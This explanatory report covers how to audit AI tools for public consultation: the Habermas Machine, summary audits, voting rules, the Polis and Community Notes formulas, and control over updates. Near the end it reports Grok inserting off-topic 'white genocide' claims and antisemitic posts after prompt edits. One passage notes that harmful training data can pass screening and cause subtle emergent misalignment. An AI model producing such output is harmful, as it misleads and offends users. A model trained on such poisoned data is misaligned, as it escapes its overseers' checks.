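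The ratings strongly affect how the system behaves. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and more recent model, did worse than the small trained model when the researchers only prompted it, so an auditor can't reproduce the tool's judgement just by substituting a stronger model. But an auditor who has the training data can run a replay test on the training itself by leaving out one group of raters, such as the over-60s, retraining the predicting model and checking whether different drafts win. The auditor would also need to know the raters' ages, or whatever else defines the group.

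### Agreement as the target

The Habermas Machine's objective is group approval, which is easy to measure and lets each member judge the statement for themselves. But people can approve of a vague or incorrect statement. The machine does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues accept that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. People's ratings also depended on a statement's length, so training on ratings can reward length as well as substance. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the human mediators' averaged 105, although participants still agreed more with the machine's after the researchers controlled for length.

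The target also rewards agreement over argument, as Palomo Hernández objects. A group split over compulsory voting might learn more from a clear account of why it is split than from a paragraph everyone can accept. In one session on that subject, the winning statement suggested encouraging people to vote without forcing them, which nobody in the group had proposed. That could be good mediation, but it also means a drafting system can present a new option as the group's own view, and a designer with a preferred policy could train it to do so.

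Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. They also point out that participants could criticise the machine's statements and preferred them to those of human mediators. The preference is weak evidence on this point, because the researchers had trained the system to win approval. The criticisms are better evidence, because the researchers measured how they changed the statements, using software to place each opinion and statement on a line between the two sides of a question. People in the minority made up 29% of a divided group on average, and the first statement gave their views a weight of 0.29. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36. Training the system to win approval therefore did not lead it to ignore minorities, at least in groups of five where each person could object.

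Participants' own opinions, by contrast, moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions that began with a disagreement, and the minority in 20% to 26%. In an online citizens' assembly with the representative sample, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The assembly heard no experts and had no fact-finding stage, so the change came from reading and criticising statements that an AI had written from other members' views.

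The researchers checked for bias by testing whether groups moved more toward a position when the machine's statements leaned that way. The groups did, slightly, but this could have been chance, and the test could have missed a modest bias. In a further analysis, groups that preferred a human mediator's statement converged in much the same way, which suggests that mediation causes most of the effect, whether a human or the machine does it.

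### Letting groups decide how to train a model

Some researchers want the people a model will serve to make these choices together. In 2024 Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, should guide how developers collect and use human feedback. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them in Polis. Anthropic then trained a model on rules that had broad support. Its staff still had to merge similar statements and turn them into training instructions, so they kept some of the power the exercise was meant to share.

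For a tool like the Habermas Machine, a group could take part at every stage:

| Stage of training | What DeepMind decided | What a group could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Practice questions | Which topics to include and which were too risky | Which topics to add or remove |
| Raters | British adults, mostly from an online platform | Whom to draw by lot from the population the tool will serve |
| Filter | An average quality rating above 5 out of 7 | Whether one side's low rating should block a draft |
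| Target | Group approval | How to weigh approval against accuracy and coverage of minority views |

Zhu and colleagues also suggest giving minority opinions extra weight in training. A majority might vote against that, so a commissioner may need to guarantee some protection for minorities before the vote.

Most cities cannot afford to train a model, and they have no say over how a supplier trained the general model behind its tool. Inspecting the supplier's training data would not rule out problems, because harmful data can pass screening, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026). But any city can test how the finished tool handles residents' words, and refuse to use it if it does badly.

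### A summary audit with invented numbers

Suppose a town asks 300 residents about closing its high street to cars. 255 are in favour and 45 are against, mostly because they have trouble walking. Before anyone uses the AI tool to summarise the responses, one supporter and one opponent of the plan agree which 45 responses are dissenting and what a summary must include to count as mentioning them.

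The auditor shuffles the 300 opinions and has the tool summarise them, 20 times in all. Three other models do the same with the same prompt, which gives 80 summaries. The two readers then mark each one without knowing which model wrote it. These are the invented results:

| Model | Mentions the dissent | Gives the main reason | Gives its rough size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's own model | 12 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
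| Model B | 19 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Model C | 18 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Model D | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The tool's own model leaves out the dissent in 8 of 20 summaries. If it were as reliable as model B, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between them only about 2% of the time. The gap with model D is much less certain, since chance would produce one that large about 15% of the time. Model D also usually mentions the opposition but not the reason for it, which is that people have trouble walking. Officials could hardly respond to the objection without knowing that reason.

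Even a model that mentions the dissent in all 20 summaries could omit it up to about 14% of the time. To show that the model omits it less than 5% of the time, the auditor would need 59 summaries in a row that mention it.

The variation also gives the operator a way to cheat. If the tool omits the dissent 40% of the time, an operator who generates five summaries has a 92% chance of getting at least one without it. The operator can publish that summary and truthfully say that nobody edited it. With model B, which omits the dissent 5% of the time, the chance is 23%. The contract should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and require the operator to publish all of them.

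A low count does not reveal why the tool drops the dissent, but a few more runs can narrow it down:

- **The view is rare.** Count how often the summaries mention a topic that 45 supporters raised, such as bicycle parking. If that disappears just as often, the tool neglects small topics in general.
- **The tool slants against the view itself.** Summarise all 45 opponents together with 45 randomly chosen supporters. If the opponents still get much less space, being outnumbered can't be the reason.
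- **The original order matters.** Summarise the opinions 20 times in the order the operator used. If the dissent vanishes more often than it does after shuffling, find out who chose that order.

The audit would test only for the dissent that the two readers chose to look for. If a single resident pointed out that fire engines use that street, all 80 summaries could leave this out without anyone noticing. Someone should read a random sample of the opinions for facts like that, however few people mention them. A summary that mentions the 45 opponents would also score a point even if it belittled them, for example by calling their concerns "understandable fears". If all four models make the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it. The results would apply only to the model and prompt that the auditor tested, and the operator may later change either.

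The audit also does not cover what people do with the summary afterwards. An official can cut the paragraph about the opponents from a summary that passed every test, so the auditor should compare the published text with the tool's saved output.

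## Checking the rule that turns many views into one result

Even when everyone ranks the same options and nobody disputes a single ballot, the aggregation rule can decide the result. Revel and Pénigaud's seven voters got a park or housing depending on how somebody counted. With three options, common rules can disagree completely. Suppose 100 people rank plans A, B and C:

- 40 rank them A, B, C.
- 35 rank them C, B, A.
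- 25 rank them B, C, A.

| Rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The plan with the most first choices wins | A, with 40 |
| Two-round runoff | The two plans with the most first choices meet in a second vote | C, by 60 to 40 over A |
| Borda | Two points for a first place, one for a second | B, with 125 points to C's 95 and A's 80 |
| Schulze | Compares the plans head to head | B, by 60 to 40 over A and 65 to 35 over C |

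Each winner has a decent case. A has the most first choices, though the other 60 people all rank it last. C beats A head to head. B has the fewest first choices, but it beats each rival head to head and nobody ranks it last. A designer who has seen or can predict the rankings could choose the winner by choosing the rule, and could easily defend the choice.

### What Arrow's theorem implies

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet four conditions at once. The rule must work for any set of rankings people might have. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must put that option higher. The group's order of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. No one person may dictate the result.

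Plurality violates the requirement about pairs in the example above. It ranks A ahead of C by 40 to 35, but if B drops out, C beats A by 60 to 40, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or C.

Every rule a designer might pick therefore has some flaw that a critic can point to, but a vendor can't conclude from this that its own rule is as good as any other. Arrow proved that no rule meets his demands for every possible set of rankings. He didn't prove how often or how badly each rule fails. A designer also can't always change the winner by changing the rule. If 55 of the 100 people had put A first, plurality, the runoff and Schulze would all have elected A.

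The theorem also covers only rankings. A tool that adds up ratings from 1 to 5 is not covered by it, but adding ratings makes sense only if one person's 4 means the same as another's. Such a tool also lets people gain influence by exaggerating.

### The Schulze method and the Habermas Machine

*Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) shows that if one option beats all the others head to head, the Schulze method always elects only that option. The method is more distinctive when majorities form a cycle, as in the earlier example where A beat B by 67 to 33, B beat C by 68 to 32, and C beat A by 65 to 35.

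The method then compares chains of victories, rating each by its weakest link. C beats A directly, with strength 65. A beats C indirectly, through B, and the weaker link in that chain is 67, so A finishes ahead of C. A finishes ahead of B for the same reason, so A wins. In effect the method overrides the narrowest majority in the circle. It doesn't escape Arrow's theorem, because if B dropped out, C would beat A.

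Tessler and colleagues' Habermas Machine uses this method twice, first in the simulated election among 16 drafts at a time and then on the members' real rankings.

The researchers wanted a rule with *independence of clones*, which means that near-copies of an option cannot change which side wins. This matters here because a language model asked for 16 drafts will often write several that barely differ. In *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018), Markus Schulze proves that his method has this property. According to *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024), very few methods have it and also guarantee that ranking a winner higher never makes it lose.

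Under a Borda count, adding a near-identical option can change the winner. If 55 people prefer a park to housing and 45 prefer housing, the park wins. But suppose the tool adds a second, near-identical housing plan, and everyone ranks it just below the original. Borda gives each option one point for every option ranked below it, so the park gets 110 points and the original housing plan wins with 145. Under the Schulze method, the park would still win. A designer who controlled the drafting could therefore win a Borda count for housing without changing any votes.

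But Schulze is a majority rule, even though the system is known for finding common ground. Suppose three members of a group of five rank draft X first and draft Y second, while the other two rank Y first and X last. Schulze elects X. With 16 drafts, Borda would give Y 72 points and X 45. Tessler and colleagues call the simulated election fair because every member's vote has equal weight. It is fair in that sense, but it gives the two members no protection against the other three. Any protection they have comes from the drafting and the round of criticism.

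An auditor can recount the stored rankings using the Borda count, or a rule that picks the draft whose lowest ranking from any member is best, and see how often a different draft wins. The auditor should also ask how the tool breaks ties. In a group of five, every head-to-head majority is 3, 4 or 5, so chains of equal strength are likely whenever there is a cycle.

### Polis and its groups

Bridging rules try to protect minorities in the count itself. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, give the tool's formula for what they call group-aware consensus. For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement:

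*P* = (1 + number who agree) / (2 + number who vote)

A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the estimate just as a disagreement does. The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme estimate. Polis then multiplies the groups' estimates together, so a statement that one group dislikes gets a low score however popular it is elsewhere.

Suppose Polis has found a group of 80 people and a group of 20, and everyone votes on two statements. Statement X has 72 supporters in the large group and 4 in the small one. Statement Y has 48 in the large group and 14 in the small one. X has more supporters in total, 76 to 62. The formula gives X 73/82 × 5/22, or about 0.20, and gives Y 49/82 × 15/22, or about 0.41, which is about twice X's score.

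That result depends on who belongs to which group, which Polis works out from the votes through a series of choices. It drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements, a number that Small and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. It fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. It then uses the votes to place people on a two-dimensional map, tries dividing them into two to five groups, and keeps the number of groups that separates people most cleanly. Small and colleagues also reported a bug that made Polis treat statements removed by moderators as if people had voted on them, which altered people's positions on the map when moderation was heavy.

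Here are the same 100 people and the same votes on X and Y, grouped in different ways:

| Groups | Score for X | Score for Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 0.75 | 0.62 | X |
| 80 and 20, as above | 0.20 | 0.41 | Y |
| Two groups of 50, each with 38 supporters of X and 31 of Y | 0.56 | 0.38 | X |
| The 80 split into four groups of 20, each with 18 supporters of X and 12 of Y, plus the original 20 | 0.13 | 0.08 | X |

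The last row shows the biggest problem with relying on the formula to protect minorities. The formula counts every group equally, whatever its size, so a majority that splits into four groups counts four times. The split could come from votes on unrelated statements. For example, an organiser might change which statement on housing came out as the consensus by adding a few seed statements that divided the majority over parking.

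The smoothing leaves another opening because it gives a group that has never voted on a statement an estimate of one half. If statement X never reached the group of 20, who are the most likely to reject it, its score would be 73/82 × 1/2, or about 0.45, and it would beat Y. Polis chooses which statements to show partly at random, favouring new ones, popular ones and those that help to place people on the map, so exposure can be uneven without any bad intent. The operator should publish how many votes each group cast on each statement, and an auditor should rerun the ranking with two, three, four and five groups.

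### The Community Notes formula

Community Notes is the system on the social network X in which users write corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. It doesn't produce group decisions, but it applies a bridging rule on a very large scale and its formula is public. It does without groups and places everyone on a continuous line. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the system's original name, predict the rating that user *u* will give note *n* as

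*r̂* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The terms are:

- *μ*, the general tendency of all users to rate notes as helpful
- *i*ᵤ, how lenient this user is
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ, the positions of the user and the note on a line of viewpoints, whose product is positive when both are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides
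- *i*ₙ, the helpfulness of the note that the other terms can't explain

The last of these is the note's score, *i*ₙ. In the 2022 version, X shows a note to the public if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40, labels it unhelpful if *i*ₙ is −0.08 or below, and otherwise waits for more ratings. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) gives the cutoff for unhelpful notes as −0.05, so anyone who replays old ratings needs the settings that were in use at the time.

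Nobody tells the software who is on the left or right. It finds the values that minimise

the sum of (*r* − *r̂*)² + 0.15(*i*ᵤ² + *i*ₙ² + *μ*²) + 0.03(*f*ᵤ² + *f*ₙ²)

over all the ratings *r* that people actually gave. The penalty on the first three terms is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so the software explains as much as it can by viewpoint before it credits a note with being helpful.

For example, suppose *μ* is 0.2 and two users, each with a leniency of 0.1, have viewpoints of 0.8 and −0.8. A partisan note with a viewpoint of 0.7 and a score of 0.1 gets predicted ratings of 0.96 from the user on its own side and −0.16 from the other. A note with a viewpoint of 0 and a score of 0.5 gets 0.8 from both. Only the second note's score reaches 0.40, even though the partisan note has a more enthusiastic supporter.

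After a first round of scoring, the software removes users whose ratings matched its provisional labels less than 66% of the time, along with users whose own notes did badly, and then scores everything again. In Wojcik and colleagues' data, these filters removed about half of all raters. The designers wanted to keep out careless and malicious users. A consultation should not copy these filters without thinking, because it would be discarding people for disagreeing with its emerging result.

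Placing viewpoints on a single line is also a choice. Wojcik and colleagues used one line because a second added little with the data they had. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that a second line clearly improved its predictions, while a third hardly helped. They interpret the second line as trust in institutions, which is plausible but less certain than the line's existence. Among heavily rated notes that barely divide people politically, X published 71.5% of those that also divided people little along the second line and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Adding the second line to the model wouldn't by itself get the unpublished notes published, because their scores stay low. Somebody would have to decide whether a note needs support across both divides, which is stricter than the present rule, or across either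 one, which is looser.

The evidence that bridging selects better notes than a large majority would is encouraging but limited. Before 2022, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be helpful. In a survey by Wojcik and colleagues, who worked for Twitter, notes chosen by this old rule made people 22% less likely to agree with a misleading post, while notes chosen by the new bridging rule made them 41% less likely. But they used the same survey to pick the new rule from several candidates, which tends to exaggerate the chosen rule's effect, and in the next survey the figure was about 26%. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) asked ten outsiders to judge 160 notes from before and after the change. The later notes scored higher on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. They also found that the bridging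 rule left more notes undecided. In a consultation, leaving a case undecided usually means keeping the status quo, which suits some participants much better than others.

### An AI mediator choosing a deal

Coordination tools have the same problem with fewer people. Suppose an AI mediator between a large platform and a small seller has found three possible deals. It estimates what each deal is worth to each side, and having no deal is worth zero to both.

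| Deal | Platform | Seller | Sum | Product | Worse-off side gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform-friendly | 10 | 3 | **13** | 30 | 3 |
| Middle | 7 | 5 | 12 | **35** | 5 |
| Equal | 5.5 | 5.5 | 11 | 30.25 | **5.5** |

A mediator that maximises total value recommends the platform-friendly deal. One that maximises the product of the two sides' gains recommends the middle deal, and one that maximises the worse-off side's gain recommends the equal deal. Economists have defended all three rules. John Nash showed in 1950 that the product rule is the only one that meets a short list of conditions for fair and efficient bargaining. A vendor could describe any of the three to the seller as "finding the best deal for both sides".

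The estimates matter as much as the rule. If the mediator measured the seller's gains in units half as large, the seller's numbers would double to 6, 10 and 11, and the middle deal would win under all three rules. The product rule is the only one whose choice never depends on the units. But it does depend on the estimate of what each side would get without a deal, because it multiplies the two sides' gains over that outcome. If the mediator decided that the platform could get more than 2.5 by walking away, the product rule would switch to the platform-friendly deal. The seller could hardly challenge that estimate if it rested on what the platform had told the mediator in private.

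Side payments can change the result again. If the numbers are in thousands of dollars, the platform could take the platform-friendly deal and pay the seller 3.5, leaving each side with 6.5. Both would prefer that to the equal deal. A mediator that never proposes payments therefore limits which deals the parties consider, and they should know that. At a minimum, the contract should name the rule, specify how the mediator estimates the value of walking away, and let each side see and dispute the numbers for its own position. An auditor can rerun past cases with the parties' labels swapped, and under all three rules, to see whether one type of client consistently does better.

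### Fixing the rule in advance and publishing the alternatives

The easiest remedy is to choose the rule before anyone knows what people think. If a city commits to the Schulze method in January, it can't have chosen it in response to votes it receives in March. The commitment has to cover every setting that could change the result, such as the number of groups, the minimum number of votes, the thresholds and the tie-breaking rule, because a promise to use "a bridging algorithm" leaves most of these choices open.

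Committing to a rule early works less well when the operator can guess the votes. A ministry that expects loud opposition from one region already knows that a bridging rule would give that region a near-veto. Using one rule for a series of consultations helps, since a rule that favours the ministry on roads may hurt it on schools. Sometimes the operator has a good reason to change the rule later, as California's staff did when the comments proved too tangled to rank. The contract can allow this if the operator publishes the reason and, where possible, the result under the original rule.

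Publishing the results under several rules is a stronger check because it shows how much the choice of rule affected the result. If plurality, the runoff, Borda and Schulze all pick the same plan, there is no need to argue about the rule. If they pick different plans, as they did with A, C and B in the opening example, the commissioner shouldn't describe any of them as simply what the public wants. Outsiders can run this check if they have the data and code. *Request a Note* (2025) describes a team that reran the Community Notes algorithm and matched 99.7% of the official labels.

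But the ballot has to record more than each person's favourite, or nobody will learn that B would have beaten both of its rivals. Complete rankings create a privacy problem, because 19 options can be ordered in so many ways that a person's ranking could identify them. The operator can avoid most of this problem by publishing only the first-choice and head-to-head totals, which are enough to check plurality, Borda and Schulze. A trusted auditor can check the other rules.

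A table showing different winners under different rules also lets the commissioner pick the result they prefer. A minister who wanted plan A could quote the plurality result and leave the others in an appendix. One rule should therefore be binding from the start, with the other results reported to show how much the outcome depends on the rule.

### Letting participants choose the rule

Letting participants choose such a powerful rule seems natural, but somebody still has to choose the rule they use to decide. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that some questions about AI development, such as how much weight each group of stakeholders should have, need a democratic answer, perhaps from a deliberative council with expert advice. Somebody would also have to choose the rule for that council's votes.

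The opening example shows how bad this regress can get. Suppose the 100 people already know how everyone ranks the plans, and they vote on whether to use plurality, the runoff or Schulze. Each person will rank the rules in the same order as they rank the plans those rules would elect. So 40 people rank plurality first, 35 the runoff and 25 Schulze. Whichever of the three rules they use to count these votes will win, so the vote can't settle which rule to use.

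Holding the vote on the rule early offers a way out of the regress. People who don't yet know which plan a rule would help have to judge it on general grounds, such as whether it protects small groups or whether they can understand it. They may then agree by such a wide margin that every reasonable way of counting gives the same answer, and the regress no longer matters. An organiser can help by showing them invented examples on an unrelated subject. This takes time, and many people will find it dull. For a small consultation, announcing the rule early and letting participants object is probably enough.

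### Rules with guarantees for minorities

Some rules come with a mathematical proof that sufficiently large minorities will be represented in the result. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes one for summarising opinions. It produces a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of the participants. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. The process asks a language model for the statement that would best suit some group of 20, assigns it to the 20 people who like it most, sets them aside, and repeats with everyone else.

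Fish and colleagues prove that the result satisfies *balanced justified representation*. Suppose there are *n* people and *k* statements in the list. If some possible statement would be worth at least a certain amount to every member of a group of at least *n*/*k* people, then at least one member must be assigned a statement from the list worth at least that much to them. The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, including ones that no participant proposed.

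The guarantee ensures a good statement for only one member of the group, and the other 19 may do worse. It also depends on the length of the list. With five statements, a minority of 20 in 100 qualifies for it. If the designer cuts the list to four, a group needs 25 people and the minority of 20 loses its protection, so the contract should fix the length before anyone contributes.

The proof also assumes that the model always finds the best statement and correctly predicts everyone's opinion of it. A sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), proves that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model makes more mistakes. But a town running the process won't know how large its model's mistakes are unless it measures them, for instance by asking a sample of participants to rate the statements and comparing their ratings with the predictions.

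They also vary the amount of text with the size of each group. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, their version would give nine-tenths of the words to the first view, whereas a list with one sentence for each view would suggest an even split. On four sets of opinions, from drug reviews and a Polis conversation, their method represented people better than four simpler methods.

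Fish and colleagues tested the original process on abortion policy, a highly divisive subject in the United States. They drew five statements from the opinions of 100 residents and showed them to 100 others. Of these, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view excellently or exceptionally, and only one felt less than well represented. In March 2025, *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* called the process the only method of its kind with verifiable guarantees of representation.

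A rule that produces a list of views cannot replace the other rules, because most decisions need a single answer. A council given five fair statements about an empty site still has to choose between a park and housing. But if the council has to publish the list next to its decision, it will find it harder to pretend that everyone agreed.

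## Checking who can change the tool after people rely on it

An audit applies only to the version of a tool that the auditor tested. The next day, the operator can rewrite a prompt, change a threshold or switch models. Whoever controls updates can therefore undo every earlier check on the question, the briefing, the summary and the counting rule.

Dependence makes this worse. In the first year, a city that dislikes an update can go back to having its own staff read the comments. After five years, those staff may have left, the old records may be in the vendor's format, and residents may be used to the platform. The city can still leave, but it will put up with many unwelcome changes before it does.

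### Community Notes up to 2024

Community Notes has an unusually full public record of changes to a collective tool while people relied on it. Twitter launched it as a pilot in January 2021. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, renamed it X, and opened the program to more countries until users everywhere could join in 2024. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025, since updated) counts about 1.4 million people who had written or rated a note by June 2026. X came to depend on these contributors too. Musk had cut much of the company's other moderation work, and by early 2025 Community Notes was its only system for correcting misleading posts, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Will Elon Musk Break with Community Notes?* (2025).

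The biggest change to the counting rule came on 28 February 2022, before Musk took over, when Twitter replaced a majority vote with the bridging formula. Bertani and colleagues note that Twitter announced the change publicly and put a banner on the screen where contributors rate notes. Other operators could do the same, although they would only be informing people, not asking for their consent.

X also publishes the scoring code and the ratings. In November 2024 Musk boasted that this let anyone recreate any note independently, and the rerun described in *Request a Note* largely supports his claim. But few people can do this, because a full run needs a high-performance computer. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues lacked the resources to reconstruct the scores as they stood on each past date. *Community Notes* (2025) reports that X uses five algorithms, depending on the region and how active its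 contributors are. *Auditing the Auditors* adds that the live system may differ in some details from the published code.

### Musk's promise to "fix" it

On 20 February 2025, Musk wrote that Community Notes was "increasingly being gamed by governments & legacy media" and that he was working to fix this. *Elon Musk says he's going to 'fix' Community Notes on X* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that Musk gave no evidence. He was replying to a post that repeated the claim that only 4% of Ukrainians approved of President Zelensky, when a recent poll had found that 57% trusted him. Notes had also corrected Musk's own posts. CJR counted at least five of his posts with notes between 16 and 23 February, and only two of those notes were still visible on 27 February.

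Notes often disappear for ordinary reasons. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that the algorithm keeps incorporating new ratings, so a note can lose its place after X has displayed it. People also game the system. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) found a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of the channel's X posts as unhelpful, and the note vanished about a day later. CJR found at least 20 similar appeals. These came from people trying to remove corrections, whereas Musk had accused governments and news organisations of gaming the system.

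Several changes followed Musk's statement. *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a 1 March entry in the project's change record, documents new thresholds for assigning notes to topics and a scoring method called RatioCRNH. In July, X let outside developers submit notes written by AI. In November, it began piloting a new scoring method. *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) connects it to complaints that notes appeared too slowly.

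None of this shows that Musk intervened to protect his own posts. The March entry came nine days after his statement, but the code it describes may already have been running, and it includes no reason for the changes. Musk had the power to intervene and had publicly said he wanted to. In 2023, engineers deployed code in another part of X to boost his posts after one about the Super Bowl got fewer views than President Biden's, according to Platformer reporting cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez. This makes interference plausible, but proof of designer capture would require a change to Community Notes that moved its results in Musk's favour.

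An outsider could look for such a change by scoring the same ratings with the code from before and after the statement, then comparing the notes on Musk's posts with other notes. In a similar experiment, *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) removed the lock that normally prevents X from rescoring notes more than 14 days old, then reran the scoring system without some raters. The same method could test an update by changing the code instead of the raters.

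### Fewer notes, and more of them from AI

Indicator (2025), a publication about online deception, found that people wrote 26% fewer notes in the first ten months of 2025 than a year earlier, and that the number of people writing each month fell by 8.4%. Musk's attack may have discouraged some writers, but there are other explanations.

One explanation is that writing notes had become less rewarding. Indicator reported that the share of notes X displayed fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. The decline began long before Musk's complaint. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested whether having a note displayed leads people to write more, by comparing new writers whose first note scored just above the display threshold with those whose first note scored just below it. Writers with a displayed note were 9.6 percentage points more likely to write another, but the margin of error runs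 from −3.3 to +23.5, so the true effect could be zero. Another explanation is that the program had run out of new countries to expand into.

Another explanation is that people switched to Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, which X users can ask to check a post. Indicator describes a study by Zhou and Hou that used data from the three months before Grok's introduction to project later participation. Over the next three months, requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. This is consistent with people switching to Grok, but other changes in those months may also have contributed.

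The decline in human notes had levelled off by the autumn. In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, Purnell (2026) counted about 60,000 to 70,000 human notes a month from September 2025 to February 2026. Purnell wrote the study for R Street, a think tank, and also argues in it against European-style regulation of platforms. The study found that 24 AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes between September and March but 13.9% of those that X displayed. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones, and the AI notes did better on every main topic, including politics.

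By this measure, the AI writers improved the service, but they also quickly changed who wrote the corrections. According to Indicator, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Human raters still decide which notes appear, so an auditor who checked only the scoring formula could have missed the change.

X decides which AI accounts may write notes, but Purnell found that it had not published its criteria, who runs the accounts, or which models they use. So few accounts write half the visible notes that admitting or removing one could noticeably affect which posts get corrected. X also lets AI accounts submit notes only on posts they classify as misleading. People can write notes defending a post too, and about 18% of the notes people write do not classify the post as misleading.

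### The Los Angeles mayoral race

After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on 2 June 2026, the Associated Press's automatic feed added one group of candidates' votes a minute before adding those of the group that included Spencer Pratt, the conservative candidate. Pratt received 21,870 votes across the two updates, but posts on X claimed that he had received none of the 24,000 votes in one update. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 proposed notes on 29 posts with about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the claim, but X displayed none of the 60. Musk had boosted accounts that made the claim.

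A bridging rule can produce this suspicious-looking result without any interference. DiResta found that the notes had plenty of ratings and blames the raters' failure to agree across party lines. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) describes the same weakness. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed 1.9 million notes written before April 2025, so the problem existed more than a year before the primary.

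Running the published code on the 60 notes would help settle the matter. If the code also left them hidden, the rule and the ratings would be enough to explain the result. If it displayed some of them, X would have to explain the difference. A rerun would not show whether X had changed which contributors saw the notes and could rate them. It also would not show why X keeps a rule with this weakness, and keeping the rule would be capture only if X did so for that effect.

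### Meta and TikTok

Outsiders can investigate X's Community Notes because they have its code and data. In late 2025, de la Fuente and colleagues found that Meta and TikTok, which have launched similar programs, had published neither their algorithms nor their notes and ratings.

Little seems to have changed at Meta. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, reported in its March 2026 opinion *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that Meta planned to publish data comparable to X's. The Board itself received only confidential summary figures. Meta replied that June in *Community Notes PAO*, promising more transparency in general terms but not committing to publish the algorithm. On its *Community Notes* page, updated on 9 September 2026, Meta said it was still working on how best to share information. By then it had ended its professional fact-checking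 program in the United States and was testing notes in 16 Latin American countries. TikTok may have opened its program since late 2025.

Meta also assures users on its page that the community decides which notes appear. If Meta raised the threshold for display, users would see fewer notes but could not tell whether Meta or the raters were responsible.

### Small edits to Grok's instructions

A single sentence in a chatbot's instructions can affect every answer it gives. In February 2025, a few days after Musk complained about Community Notes, users who opened Grok's displayed reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. xAI's head of engineering, Igor Babuschkin, confirmed the change. He said that an employee had made it without asking and that the team had reversed it, CJR reported.

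In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor the answers around the clock. In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks after an update that xAI said was live for 16 hours. The company removed the instructions in the update that it blamed for the posts, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

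These statements are good evidence that small edits changed the answers, but weaker evidence about why anyone made the edits, because xAI was explaining its own failures. Users noticed the edits because the results were bizarre or the instruction was visible. If an operator told a deliberation tool to give slightly less space to tenants' complaints, the results probably wouldn't be strange enough for anyone to notice.

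### When the supplier changes the model

A tool's results can also change when its operator does nothing. Many tools send text to a model that runs on the supplier's computers. If the supplier updates the model under the same name, the same prompt can produce a different summary the next day. Even a supplier with no stake in the consultation might make a safety filter stricter, for example, and the model might then leave out angry comments about immigration. The update would affect every tool that uses the model at once.

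Suppliers also withdraw old models. In 2025, California's data office used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find themes in the wildfire comments, and Anthropic retired the model that October. If an auditor now sorts the comments with a newer model and gets different themes, the auditor can't easily tell whether the original analysis was poor or the new model just sorts comments differently.

A commissioner should therefore ask for a dated version of the model, notice before the supplier withdraws it, and a promise that it will remain available until the deliberation ends. A small town has little power to demand this of a large company. It can instead use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so the supplier cannot change the town's copy. The town then has to pay for computers and someone to maintain them, and the model may be less capable. With either kind of model, the operator should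 save every prompt, input and output, which costs very little.

### A procedure for updates

A commissioner can write these steps into the contract before the first deliberation:

| Step | What the operator must do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | Leave the model, prompts, code and settings alone from the first contribution to the published result | Known bugs stay for weeks, and keeping an old model may cost extra |
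| Public change log | Record each change, its date, its reason and who asked for it | A little staff time, and some risk of helping people who want to game the tool |
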